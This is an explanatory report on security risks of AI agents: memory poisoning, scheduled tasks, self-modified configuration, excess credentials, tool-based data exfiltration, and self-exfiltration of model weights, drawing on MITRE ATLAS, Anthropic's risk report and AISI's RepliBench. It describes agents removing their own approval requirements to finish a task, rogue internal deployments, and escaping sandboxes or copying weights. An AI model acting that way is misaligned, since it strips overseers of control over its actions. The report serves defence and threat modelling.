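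According to Microsoft's guidance, classifiers in Microsoft 365 check text for prompt injection and remove what they find before anything goes into memory. Copilot is also designed to check whether an explicit memory write matches what the user wanted. Memory updates appear in the organisation's audit log, alongside its other security records. Microsoft gives no figures for how many poisoned memories these checks stop.

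The company's stated goal is to trace a memory from the source document, through the decision to save it, to its influence on later interactions. The last part is likely to be the hardest. A log can show that a session loaded a memory, but showing that the memory changed the answer takes more work. Delays also make tracing harder. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case, modelled on patterns from real research, in which an assistant reads a hostile document and changes its memory only days later, during an unrelated conversation. An investigator who looked only at that conversation would miss the cause.

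Two of Microsoft's design principles go beyond recording what was saved. The first is to treat reading a memory as a risk in its own right. An entry that was safe when it was saved may later be out of date or altered, so the application should recheck its relevance, freshness and integrity before using it. The second is to enforce boundaries with deterministic software, because prompts alone are unreliable. A developer who only tells the model never to save instructions from emails is relying on the model's judgement, which prompt injection can defeat.

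Microsoft also wants users to be able to see, edit and delete what an assistant remembers. This is useful, but Microsoft warned in its February report that people may not suspect manipulation and, if they do, may not know how to check for it. Protection therefore can't depend on users looking through their settings.

### Why one scheduling feature serves several tactics

Intruders used schedulers long before there were AI agents. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) covers the misuse of scheduling features, found in all major operating systems, that start a program at a chosen time. The attackers behind the 2025 wiper attacks in Poland, for example, scheduled tasks on network devices to run their scripts every week. Y-Security's copy of the entry, *T1053 Scheduled Task/Job*, lists the technique under execution, persistence and privilege escalation.

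A scheduled task falls under the three tactics because of what it contains. It names a program to run, which is execution. It also sets a time or a repeating pattern, which the operating system keeps when the machine restarts, and this gives persistence. Finally, it specifies the account the program will run under. If that account has more permissions than the person who created the task, the task also provides privilege escalation.

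A task may also run on a different machine. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), which covers a scheduling utility called At, also mentions remote execution as part of lateral movement. An intruder can pursue each of these aims by changing the settings of one ordinary feature. Whether a particular task serves one aim or several depends on its settings and on what the system allows.

An agent's scheduler has similar settings, but while a conventional task usually starts a fixed program, an agent's task may be a sentence such as "Check the shared mailbox and deal with anything urgent". The model interprets that sentence again on each run, based on what is in the mailbox. Someone who approves the task therefore approves a range of possible actions, which depends on the tools and accounts the run can use.

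### What ATLAS has in place of a scheduling entry

Of the nine persistence techniques in ATLAS 2026.07, two deal with the model and its training data. The other seven deal with an agent's context, its settings, its tools, the data behind those tools, databases that an application searches on the model's behalf, hostile text left where an AI will later read it, and self-replicating prompts. All nine involve content that stays in place or copies itself, and none covers an agent's own scheduler, which restarts the agent at a set time.

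MITRE's nearest entries are under other tactics. Delay Execution of LLM Instructions covers hostile instructions that wait for a later event, such as the user's next message. It is under Defense Evasion because MITRE describes the delay as a way around controls, and it doesn't require a scheduler. Triggered prompt injection, under Execution, covers hostile text that takes effect when a later action or system event triggers it. Activation Triggers, under Discovery, covers an adversary finding out what makes an agent start, but not creating a trigger.

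Event triggers deserve as much attention as timers. In one ATLAS case study, researchers inferred that a company's agent started work whenever an email arrived, so anyone who could write to that address could start a run. An outsider may still influence what an agent on an hourly timer reads, but not when it runs.

A scheduling entry would fit ATLAS's usual practice of repeating ATT&CK techniques that matter for AI systems, such as Process Discovery and OS Credential Dumping. Analysts who use both catalogues arguably don't need it, because they will find the scheduler entry in ATT&CK.

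The omission also makes relevant defences harder to find. For example, ATLAS recommends that companies decommission an agent when they no longer need its role, which would help with forgotten tasks. MITRE links this measure to techniques including tool misuse and data collection, but to none of the nine persistence techniques. Another mitigation limits an agent's iterations, tool calls and running time, and MITRE links it to techniques that run up costs or overload a service. A team that looked up defences only under persistence would find neither, although both would limit a task that goes on for too long.

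### How current agents work unattended

Recurring work is now an ordinary feature of consumer agents. OpenAI launched its Dots agents for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as proactive assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". OpenAI enables them by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, so an organisation may have Dots before its security team has considered them.

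A Dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, can keep working after the user closes the app. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. OpenAI's other examples include watching for suitable apartments and looking for leads for a small business. Some of these tasks, such as watching a bill, have no natural end. An apartment search should end when the user signs a lease, but the agent may not learn that this has happened.

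These jobs also vary in how much the agent does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot detects that a television the user bought has become cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The monitoring runs by itself. Requiring approval just before the refund request is sensible because the earlier steps only gather information.

OpenAI's workspace agents, which are for organisations, can also run on schedules or triggers. By default, they need human approval for actions that can change something, but an agent's author can configure this requirement. Authors have a reason to relax it for unattended work, since an overnight task may otherwise have to wait until someone is awake to approve it.

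### Whose authority a run uses

In an ordinary session, the person giving the instruction is usually there to see at least some of what follows. During a scheduled run, no one is there to give instructions, so the agent has to use authority that someone gave it earlier.

For a Dot, that authority often comes from its user. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. The website may then treat the agent much like the account holder. Purchases in ChatGPT need the user's approval, according to Ortiz, but an account can expose a lot of private information even without a purchase.

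Connected apps work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act on the user's behalf. They don't change what the account can reach. If a user's account has access to a whole shared drive, it keeps that access even when the user limits when ChatGPT can read the drive. The document also says that people can set defaults before they connect an account, so a permission may already be in place when the account is connected.

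What a workspace agent can reach during a run depends partly on the permissions in the source system and partly on how the agent proves its identity to that system. A task that uses its creator's login may gain access when the creator is promoted, even if its wording hasn't changed. If it uses a shared account, it may keep running with the same access long after the creator has left the company and the task is no longer needed.

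Keverenge reports that Dots will soon get their own email addresses. The addresses could help an investigator tell an agent's messages from its user's, but they could also give outsiders a direct way to send text to the agent.

In ATT&CK, MITRE recommends running scheduled tasks under the authenticated user's account instead of the operating system's most powerful account. The equivalent for an agent is to give each task no more permissions than the person who requested it has, and preferably fewer. For example, a task that monitors one bill doesn't need access to the user's entire mailbox.

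### One approval, 720 runs

A permission that stays valid after the moment someone granted it is a standing permission. Its reach depends on how often the task runs and how long the permission lasts:

runs covered = runs per day × days the permission lasts

If a user approves an hourly task and leaves it for 30 days, it runs 24 × 30 = 720 times on that one approval, which the user gave before there were any results to look at.

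Small risks add up over many runs. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a problem, independently of the others. The chance of at least one problem in *n* runs is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| How long one approval lasts | Hourly runs covered | Chance of at least one problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run | 1 | 0.1% |
| One day | 24 | 2.4% |
| One week | 168 | 15% |
| 30 days | 720 | 51% |

The last column depends heavily on runs being independent, and in practice they often won't be. Each run reads the same sources with the same permissions, so a fault in one of them may spoil a long series of runs or none at all. The expected number of faulty runs over the 30 days is 0.72 either way, but correlated faults come in clusters. If a web page that the task reads changes on the tenth day and nobody checks until the thirtieth, the task will have run 480 times since the change.

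Asking for approval before every run would avoid this, but 720 requests a month would defeat the purpose of scheduling, and people would soon stop reading them. The practical choice is how much work one approval should cover.

### Expiry dates, task lists and renewed approval

The simplest limit on a scheduled task is an expiry date. If the permission for an hourly task lasts a week, each approval covers at most 168 runs. Keeping the task going for 30 days then takes five approvals, including the first, which is manageable. The scheduler should enforce the date, because the model might not follow an instruction to stop after a week.

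Expiry also carries a risk. A task that watches for a payment deadline could lapse just before the deadline, and the user might believe the agent was still watching. The application should therefore warn the user before a task ends. A task that only reads public web pages can reasonably run for longer than one that sends messages or uses a confidential account.

ATT&CK is less helpful here than with accounts. MITRE's five mitigations for scheduled tasks cover auditing, who may create or change tasks, and the privileges they run with. None of them requires an end date, which makes sense for operating systems, where many maintenance tasks are supposed to run indefinitely. But running indefinitely is a poor default for an agent whose user wanted help with one apartment search.

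People also need a way to see which tasks exist. MITRE's *Scheduled Job Creation* (2021) treats the creation of a job as an event that defenders can record, whether the job starts at a set time or in response to a trigger. Its examples of log sources include operating systems and container platforms. But an agent's tasks may exist only in its maker's application. A company then can't rely on those logs and needs a list from the maker.

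A useful list of scheduled tasks would show who created each task, what it does, which account it uses, when it last ran, when it will next run, and when it expires. It should include tasks the agent created while doing other work, since these are the easiest to overlook. The application should draw the list from the scheduler's records, because the agent's answer to a user who asks what it has scheduled is model output and may leave something out. Users can check their own tasks, but a company also needs to see those of all its staff, or nobody will notice the tasks of people who have left.

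Approval should lapse when a task changes in a way that matters, such as when it gains a new recipient, tool or account, or starts running hourly instead of daily. Correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't require new approval. If the bill-watching agent finds a cheaper provider, the user should have to approve the change of contract separately, because the original task was only to look for offers.

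This remedy can't catch every change, because a task may behave differently without being edited if the website it reads has new content or the memory it loads has a new entry. An expiry date still limits the damage in those cases, and a record of what each run did helps the user decide whether to renew the task.

One approval can permit 720 runs a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many tasks people abandon. A field study would have to count the live tasks in real deployments and determine which are still useful. It could look for tasks whose creator has left, whose results nobody has opened for a month, or whose original job is finished. The most informative result would be how many times each task has run since it stopped being useful, because an abandoned weekly task runs about four times a month and an abandoned hourly one runs 720 times.

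## Settings, credentials and wider authority

Memory and scheduled tasks affect what an agent does later, while settings affect which tools it has, which accounts those tools use and which actions need a person's approval. An agent that can change its settings, or that comes across a login with wider access, may end up with more authority than anyone chose to give it.

### How an agent can reach its own settings

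An agent's settings are usually ordinary files or database records that the application reads when a session starts. Any tool that can write to where they are stored can change them.

Suppose a company lets its AI office assistant edit documents on a shared drive so that it can update minutes and price lists. The IT department keeps the assistant's standing instructions in a document on the same drive. The assistant can therefore rewrite its own instructions, although nobody intended to allow this.

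Tools that call administrative services can have the same effect. Staff use these services to create accounts, assign permissions and connect new applications. An agent that helps new employees get started may need to create accounts there. If its access also covers its own account, it can change its own permissions.

Some settings are text that the model reads, such as the system prompt. A change to that text matters only if the model follows it. Other settings control the software around the model, such as a rule that every outgoing email needs approval. Once someone switches that rule off, the application no longer requires approval, however well the model behaves. Training a model to ignore hostile text does not protect against such a change once it has been made.

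### Modify AI Agent Configuration

MITRE added the entry Modify AI Agent Configuration to ATLAS in September 2025 and labels it "demonstrated". The entry covers changes to an agent's configuration files, including its system prompt, its knowledge sources and the settings of its connected tools.

According to the entry, such a change persists "beyond the life of a single agent". Restarting the assistant doesn't undo it, and neither does replacing the assistant with one that loads the same settings. The change also affects every agent that shares the configuration. A false record in an assistant's memory typically affects one user, but a company that runs 2,000 assistants from one configuration would have the same fault in all of them.

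The entry also covers changes that weaken security controls, including controls that keep an agent from taking harmful actions without human oversight. MITRE therefore lists the technique under both Persistence and Defense Evasion. In ATT&CK, MITRE now divides Defense Evasion into separate tactics. Judging by their names, switching off an approval rule would belong under Defense Impairment.

MITRE's omission of the technique from privilege escalation is harder to defend. An agent that no longer needs approval to send email can do alone what used to require someone's consent, which seems to fit MITRE's broad definition of the tactic. MITRE may have left the technique out because the agent's account has the same permissions before and after the change. A team that reads only the entries under privilege escalation will miss this technique.

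The entry describes an adversary, but an agent can make the same change without one. An overnight task may stall while waiting for approval. If the agent is supposed to finish the job and can edit its settings, it may remove the approval requirement as it would any other obstacle. The requirement then stays off for everyone else's tasks too.

### Keeping the rules out of reach

An agent should not be able to change the rules that govern it, because it could then remove its own limits. The simplest safeguard is to give the agent's tools read-only access to the settings they need, and to allow changes only from a separate account that none of the tools can use.

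MITRE recommends that red teams attempt unauthorised changes to system prompts, tools, knowledge sources, security settings and approval requirements. The company can use the results to improve its access controls, process for approving changes, integrity monitoring and ability to restore a trusted configuration. Integrity monitoring, which compares the current settings with an approved copy, is useful even where access controls are good, because someone may have overlooked a way in.

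The main objection to the principle is that people like agents that can set themselves up. A user who wants to connect a second calendar would rather ask the assistant than look through menus. One compromise is to have the agent draft the change and a person apply it through a channel the agent can't use. That person should see the exact difference between the old and new settings, because the agent's summary might leave something out.

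Some settings, such as the date format an agent uses, are safe for it to change without this treatment. A reasonable test is whether the change would let the agent do something new or skip a check. Adding a knowledge source is a borderline case, because it looks like a preference but brings new text into later sessions. Knowledge sources are probably best treated as rules, since that text may come from a stranger.

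The principle also has to cover indirect control. A company may lock the main settings file and forget that the application loads part of the system prompt from a shared document. To find such gaps, the company has to list everything the application reads at the start of a session and check which people and tools can write to each item. The list should include the settings of other agents, because a tool may be able to reach them even when its own agent's settings are locked.

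### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege is that people and programs should have only the permissions their work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 as one of their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. For example, a caretaker who only changes light bulbs in the hallways of a block of flats should carry a front-door key rather than a master key. This limits the damage whatever the cause, because nobody can use the front-door key to enter a flat if it is stolen, and the caretaker can't carelessly leave a flat unlocked.

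Suppose the caretaker does need the master key, because some of the work is in the tenants' storerooms. A tenant asks the caretaker to clear out storeroom 7, which belongs to a neighbour and which the tenant has no key to. The caretaker assumes the request is in order, opens the room with the master key and empties it. The neighbour's belongings are gone, even though nobody picked a lock, the tenant was entitled to ask for help and the caretaker was entitled to open the door.

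The caretaker is a confused deputy, someone who acts for others and uses their own authority for a request that should have depended on the requester's authority. Hardy (1988) introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* with a "nearly true story" from about 1977, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Staff at Tymshare gave a compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics about its use. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

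Hardy considers several obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't rely on a list of sensitive files either, because someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code had been correct when written, and became wrong only when staff gave the compiler an extra permission. Tymshare then added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

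Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies something and carries permission to use it. In the block of flats, the tenant would hand over a storeroom key with the request, and the caretaker would use that key instead of the master key. A tenant without the key to storeroom 7 couldn't get it emptied. Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, which developed an operating system based on capabilities, so he had an interest in this conclusion. His diagnosis, that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate, is convincing even for readers who prefer another remedy.

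An office assistant has the same problem with more people involved, because it has authority from both the company and its user, and it also reads text from strangers. An assistant that shows a junior employee the director's calendar is a confused deputy, because it uses the company's authority instead of the employee's. MITRE recommends that an agent representing one user have no permissions the user lacks, and that each call to a tool shared by several agents carry the permissions and restrictions of the agent making it.

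Giving the assistant the user's permissions doesn't solve prompt injection. If a supplier's email hijacks the assistant while it is working for the sales manager, the assistant still has the sales manager's authority, which may well cover the customer list. Hardy mentions the related problem of Trojan horses, harmful programs that look useful and exploit the authority people lend them by running them. As with scheduled tasks, the remedy is to give the agent less authority than the user has.

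### Three routes to wider authority

An agent can have more authority than its task needs if its permissions are too broad, if one of its tools can reach a credential such as a password or access key, or if its sandbox fails to isolate it from the host machine. ATLAS has entries for all three.

| Route | ATLAS technique | What the technique covers |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions broader than the task needs | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Using access to an agent to call the tools it has |
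| Credentials within a tool's reach | RAG Credential Harvesting | Collecting credentials from internal documents that an AI system can search |
| Credentials within a tool's reach | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Taking credentials for other tools or services from an agent's settings |
| Credentials within a tool's reach | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Using an agent's tools to collect credentials from connected sources, such as email or notes |
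| Failure of isolation | Escape to Host | Breaking out of a container or virtual machine to reach the machine that runs it |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. A container is a lightweight sandbox.

MITRE labels all five techniques "demonstrated", so their maturity ratings don't help a company decide which to deal with first. But ATLAS also has a general entry for poorly protected credentials, Unsecured Credentials, which MITRE labels "realized". The agent techniques are largely new ways to find those same credentials, so treating them as only a research concern would be unwise.

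The three credential techniques come under a separate tactic, Credential Access. This makes sense because a credential widens an agent's authority only when the agent or someone else uses it to access something the agent couldn't already access. An agent can find a credential without an adversary's involvement. For example, an employee might paste a password into a project document, which the company's search system then indexes. Months later, the company's AI assistant could include the password in its answer to a harmless question about how to log in.

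A flaw in the sandbox software can break isolation. Changes to an agent's settings can too, because, as MITRE notes, they can cause tools to run outside the sandbox.

### Why broad permissions need no break-in

An agent with broad permissions logs in with the account its operator gave it and calls tools its operator connected. Suppose the office assistant's account can edit 40 shared folders, but its task involves only three. If the assistant deletes files from one of the other 37, the deletion passes every check, and the log records an authorised action by an authorised account.

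The term "privilege escalation" fits awkwardly with agents that have excessive permissions. MITRE's definition describes an intruder who can often get into a network with low-level access but needs higher permissions to go further. Such an agent may have had all the authority it needed from the start, so on a strict reading it hasn't escalated its privileges.

The definition can be stretched to cover some of these cases. MITRE includes misconfigurations among the weaknesses that intruders exploit, and excessive permissions are arguably a misconfiguration. An outsider who hijacks the assistant gains permissions, but an assistant that deletes the wrong folder while tidying up does not. "Wider authority" is a clearer term for that case. It means authority beyond what the task needs, whenever the agent got it.

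An alarm that reports when an ordinary account becomes an administrator can't detect an agent that was an administrator all along. To find that agent, defenders have to compare what its account can do with what its task requires, which they can do before it ever runs. The hard part is describing the task precisely. "Update the price lists in these three folders" is specific enough for the comparison, but "help the sales team" could justify almost any permission.

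### A defence for each route

The standard defence against broad permissions is role-based access control. An administrator defines a narrow role, such as updating price lists, and gives the agent's account only the permissions that go with it. MITRE also recommends attribute-based control, in which access depends on properties of the user, the data or the situation.

Both work best when the agent's job is predictable, but people value general assistants because they can ask them for almost anything. An administrator has to choose between granting too much and blocking useful requests. It can help to divide the work, so that one agent might read incoming email without being able to send any, while another sends email but never reads messages from strangers. Much of the benefit is lost if the reading agent can pass a stranger's text to the sending agent unchecked.

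Credentials should be short-lived and stay outside the agent. A model only outputs a request for an action, so it doesn't need to see a password. The application can get the credential from a secret manager, a service for storing credentials securely, and attach it after the model makes its request. MITRE observes that people often put credentials in less protected places for convenience. A short lifetime limits the damage when a credential leaks, because someone who finds a one-hour key can use it for an hour at most, while a one-year key may be usable for up to a year.

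A hijacked agent can still misuse a tool whose credential it never sees, because the application attaches the credential to harmful requests as well as legitimate ones. Short-lived keys don't address old passwords in documents and emails, so the company has to find and remove them, and change the passwords on the affected accounts. MITRE's guardrails include filters that detect credentials in tool results and can remove them before the model receives the text.

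Storing settings out of the agent's reach supports these defences, because an agent that can edit its own role can widen it.

For isolation, MITRE recommends limiting a sandbox's resources and network access and building it from a clean base image before each run. Each run then starts in a fresh copy of a known, approved environment, without anything an earlier run left in the sandbox. Files the agent will need again must be stored elsewhere, and that storage needs the same care as the agent's memory.

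Rebuilding a sandbox from a clean image doesn't make it harder to escape from, and it won't remove anything that has already reached the host. MITRE doesn't link this measure to the Escape to Host technique. Companies also need to keep the sandbox software up to date and run it on a host with no stored credentials, confidential files or connection to the company's internal network, so that an agent that escapes finds much less it can use.

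### What MITRE found in OpenClaw

On 9 February 2026 MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw, which can complete tasks across a user's systems without continuous oversight. MITRE examined four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February and combined their ATLAS techniques in one graph. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration.

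MITRE uses the frequency of a technique to identify the most likely vulnerabilities. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), which announced the results, describes techniques "that adversaries rely on". Four cases are weak evidence of such reliance, especially since all four came from security researchers, who choose what to test, and concerned the same product. They are good evidence of what was possible with OpenClaw in early 2026, but provide little evidence of how often criminals use these techniques against other agents.

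MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". It adds that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, so it can't mean "unique" literally.

MITRE's investigation is more persuasive about the kind of weakness involved. It suggests that the most dangerous attacks may abuse trust, configuration and autonomy rather than rely on low-level bugs alone. It describes single agents with full access to files, credentials and the network, and with "no privilege boundaries or approval gates". Such an agent has little need to escalate its privileges. One of the four cases did also involve a software flaw, which is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

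In the February report, MITRE listed the mitigations for both Modify AI Agent Configuration and Escape to Host as "Still Under Investigation". By the July release of ATLAS, it had linked red teaming to the configuration technique as a mitigation. A red team can discover that an agent can rewrite its own settings, but the company using the agent still has to move those settings somewhere the agent can't reach.

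## Outbound tools and self-exfiltration

People use words such as "exfiltration", "escape" and "self-replication" for four different events. An agent may send data out through an ordinary tool, start another agent, copy its own instructions and memory to another machine, or move its model's weights. Only the last is self-exfiltration, and it needs access that very few agents have.

| Event | Access it requires | Closest ATLAS entry | Maturity |
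|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data out through a tool | Data worth sending, and a tool that writes where an outsider can read | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |
| Starting another agent | Somewhere to run it, a model it can call and permission to start it | Deploy AI Agent | Realized |
| Copying instructions and memory to another host | Read access to both, a way to send them and a machine to run the copy | No single entry | None |
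| Moving model weights | Read access to the weight files and a connection that can carry them | AI Artifact Collection and Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Both realized |

The label "Realized" means that threat actors have used a technique in real incidents. MITRE describes each of these techniques as something an adversary does to a victim. In the last row, the label refers to adversaries who took models, datasets or related files. None of the entries describes an AI system taking its own weights. Like Escape to Host, Exfiltration via Cyber Means has only the Enterprise label, so a reader who filters for agents would miss it.

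### Sending data out through an ordinary tool

MITRE's entry on exfiltration through tools covers tools that can write data. Sensitive information goes into a tool's inputs as part of an action that looks legitimate, and ends up in an inbox, document or server that the adversary controls. The examples include sending email and generating images and videos. A tool for editing shared documents also counts if even one outside partner can open them.

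Tools meant only for reading can also send data out. A web search sends the query to another company's server, so if the office assistant puts a customer's name and medical complaint into a query, it has disclosed them to that company. The entry's wording doesn't obviously cover read-only tools like search, but a list of outbound tools should include them.

The tool itself may also be malicious. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message and secretly copies it to an adversary, and cites a report of a backdoored connector for the email service Postmark that stole users' emails. The model doesn't have to follow any hostile instruction, because the tool's own code steals the data. Since the entry on exfiltration includes malicious tools, its "realized" label doesn't by itself show that anyone has fooled a model, let alone that a model chose to leak anything.

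MITRE recommends restricting tool calls once untrusted data has entered the model's input, and considering whether to require user confirmation for every action with serious consequences. This would prevent the office assistant from reading a stranger's email and then sending a customer list on its own. It would also interrupt the user often, because much of an office assistant's work starts with an incoming email. Fixing the recipients in code avoids most of these interruptions.

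Another recommendation is to check tool inputs and outputs for sensitive information using software outside the agent, so that the check still runs if someone hijacks the agent. The check is likely to work better on data with a regular format, such as card numbers, than on a confidential plan written in prose. It can't catch a malicious tool that changes the message after the check, so the company also has to limit which servers the tool can contact.

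### Starting another agent

In MITRE's Deploy AI Agent technique, the intruder runs an agent inside the victim's network, so no data has to leave the company. MITRE notes that the intruder may give the agent excessive permissions and turn off user interactions so that nothing blocks its actions. The agent can call the same remote model as the company's other agents, perhaps on the same account.

The event therefore involves persistence and wider authority more than exfiltration. A second agent has its own loop, so it may keep running after someone stops the first, and its settings may also be looser.

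It is often harmless for one agent to start another. Many applications do this to delegate part of a job, and a company that banned it would lose a useful feature. It makes more sense to require that a new agent has no more authority than the one that started it, stops when the task ends, and appears in the company's list of running agents. The software that starts agents, rather than the first agent's prompt, should enforce these rules.

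The entry's "realized" label provides no evidence about how often an agent starts another one against its operator's wishes.

### Copying instructions and memory to another host

Much of what distinguishes one company's office assistant from another's is text: its system prompt, memory, settings and list of tools. Someone who copies this text to another machine, adds software to run the agent loop and connects that software to the same model will have an agent that behaves much like the original. With a different model, the copy would have the same instructions and memories but different abilities.

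ATLAS covers parts of this event. Finding out how an agent is set up falls under Discover AI Agent Configuration, and sending the files out is exfiltration. Deploy AI Agent doesn't quite fit the copied agent, because it covers agents running in the victim's environment. The entry on self-replicating prompts is similar, but it covers text that spreads rather than a whole agent that moves.

A copied agent still depends on other people's services. It can't open the company's calendar without a valid credential, and it can't generate text unless a model provider answers its requests. The company can revoke the credentials, and the provider can close the account. Even if nobody runs the copy, its memory may contain client names and project details, so the company should treat the copying as a data leak.

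The provider loses this control if the copy runs on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In that case the agent has continued elsewhere without stealing any weights. Preventing self-exfiltration therefore doesn't necessarily prevent replication, or vice versa.

### Why a remote model's weights are out of reach

Most companies use a model through a remote service. The application sends text to the provider and receives text back, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The access key lets the application send requests to the model, but no ordinary request returns the weights. Even if the office assistant gained administrator rights on every computer in the company, it wouldn't find the weights there.

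The agent could try to break into the provider's network over the internet, but its tools would give it no special route in, and it would face the same defences as any other outsider.

In a technique called Extract AI Model, an adversary queries a model, collects the answers and trains a separate model to imitate it. This is a serious commercial threat, but it does not move the original weights. MITRE labels the technique "realized" and describes the result as a functional copy, though the imitation has different weights and may behave differently on questions the adversary never asked. Making the copy also takes the means to train a model and a great many queries, which a provider can limit by user, key or device.

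The separation is weaker in two kinds of deployment. When a provider runs tools such as code execution on its own servers, the same organisation holds both the tools and the weights, so keeping them apart depends on the sandbox and internal network. When a company runs an open-weight model itself, the weights may be on the same machine as the agent's tools, and the agent may then be able to copy them. This matters little to the company if the weights are already public, but more if it has trained the model further on private data.

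### Agents inside the developer's own infrastructure

AI developers use agents to write code, run experiments and manage training. Some of this work involves model weights directly. Training runs save new versions of the weights, tests load them, and public services need copies on many machines. Developers therefore move weights routinely, and a harmful transfer may differ from an ordinary one only in its destination. Least privilege is hard to apply when a task requires access to the files that most need protection.

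In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers how a model might copy its own weights, or those of another model, to an outside server. To run there, the model would also need software and a way to buy or steal computing power. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause would be "a particularly egregious work-around for an obstacle to task completion", perhaps during a long and difficult job. Because this would be overreach rather than a hidden plan, preparing only for a scheming model would be a mistake.

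Anthropic counts both the model's apparent lack of any inclination to escape and the likelihood that an escaped model would struggle to do major or irreversible harm as moderate mitigating factors. It counts security on the model's weights, combined with other safeguards, as only a weak factor, although it believes that any given escape attempt would be somewhat unlikely to succeed.

These are a developer's judgements about its own product, and the second moderate factor will weaken as models improve. The report also identifies a harm that doesn't depend on the model's skill. Once the weights are on a poorly protected server, criminals may be able to steal them, even if the model fails to operate independently.

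The stated scope of the security programme is more worrying. Anthropic designed its protections for these weights against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic presumably had employees in mind, but an agent assigned to work on those systems would have the same access. The company also acknowledges that it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, and that it didn't design its current blocking measures specifically for the dangers in the report.

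MITRE recommends access controls on internal collections of models, limits on who can reach production models, and encryption. Encryption protects stored files, but a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an agent that controls the machine may still be able to reach the weights.

An agent could also escape its developer's control without sending anything out. Anthropic calls this a persistent rogue internal deployment, in which a copy of the model runs for a sustained period on the company's own systems with reduced safeguards. The copy might have its own chips, or only privileged access to a model service that is already running. The motive could again be mundane. According to the report, it is at least somewhat plausible that such a deployment would help a model finish a task, for example by getting around permissions or rate limits.

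Deploy AI Agent matches this more closely than any exfiltration entry does, and limits on outbound traffic would not prevent it. The developer has to control who or what can start a model and use its chips. It helps that the chips are scarce and extremely valuable, so many employees have reason to investigate unexpected use.

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating covers many kinds of misaligned behaviour, so it isn't a new estimate of the chance of self-exfiltration.

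### What replication tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

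The 11 tests cover four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at the early work of obtaining computing power and money than at replicating and keeping their access. A score of 60 percent is a success rate on separate, simplified tasks, not on complete attempts to replicate.

The results are also dated, since the report only covers models released up to October 2025, before Mythos Preview. AISI adds that its tests may underestimate what models can do. Scores were rising rapidly before then, so the 2025 results are more useful as a record of the trend than as an estimate of what current models can do.

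In its April 2026 discussion of self-exfiltration, Anthropic described keeping a self-sufficient operation going without detection as "likely near or beyond the limits" of Mythos Preview's capabilities. This agrees with the earlier finding that the late stages are the hardest, but it is a judgement rather than a score, so it can't be placed on the same scale as the RepliBench results. "Near" and "beyond" would also mean very different things to a security team.

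### From separate stages to a whole replication

Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success at each step of an attack, and the same arithmetic helps here. The figures below are invented. Each stage's probability assumes the model has succeeded at all earlier stages.

| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage | Average | All four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
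| Even profile | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| Uneven profile | 95% | 95% | 45% | 5% | 60% | 2% |

The two models have the same average success rate, but the first is more than six times as likely to complete the whole sequence, so the average alone is a poor guide to the danger. The second model's uneven profile also means that its danger could grow quickly. If its success rate at the last stage rose from 5 to 50 percent, its chance of completing all four stages would rise tenfold, to about 20 percent.

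The chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, as it does with repeated runs of a scheduled task. If each attempt had a 13 percent chance, ten independent attempts would have about a 75 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, the chance could be lower, because a failure could alert the defenders or the same obstacle could stop the model every time.

Passing a stage shows that a model can do a simplified version of one thing replication requires, so the developer can no longer rely on the model's inability to do it. Passing every stage separately would be stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't show that the model could complete a long operation, where a small early mistake may cause trouble much later. AISI points out that a real attempt would also involve completing several actions in sequence without detection, and that success in its tests doesn't guarantee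 success in a real setting.

The tests also don't show whether a model would try to replicate without being asked. AISI reported no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. That is reassuring about the models of 2025, but it doesn't establish how later ones will behave.

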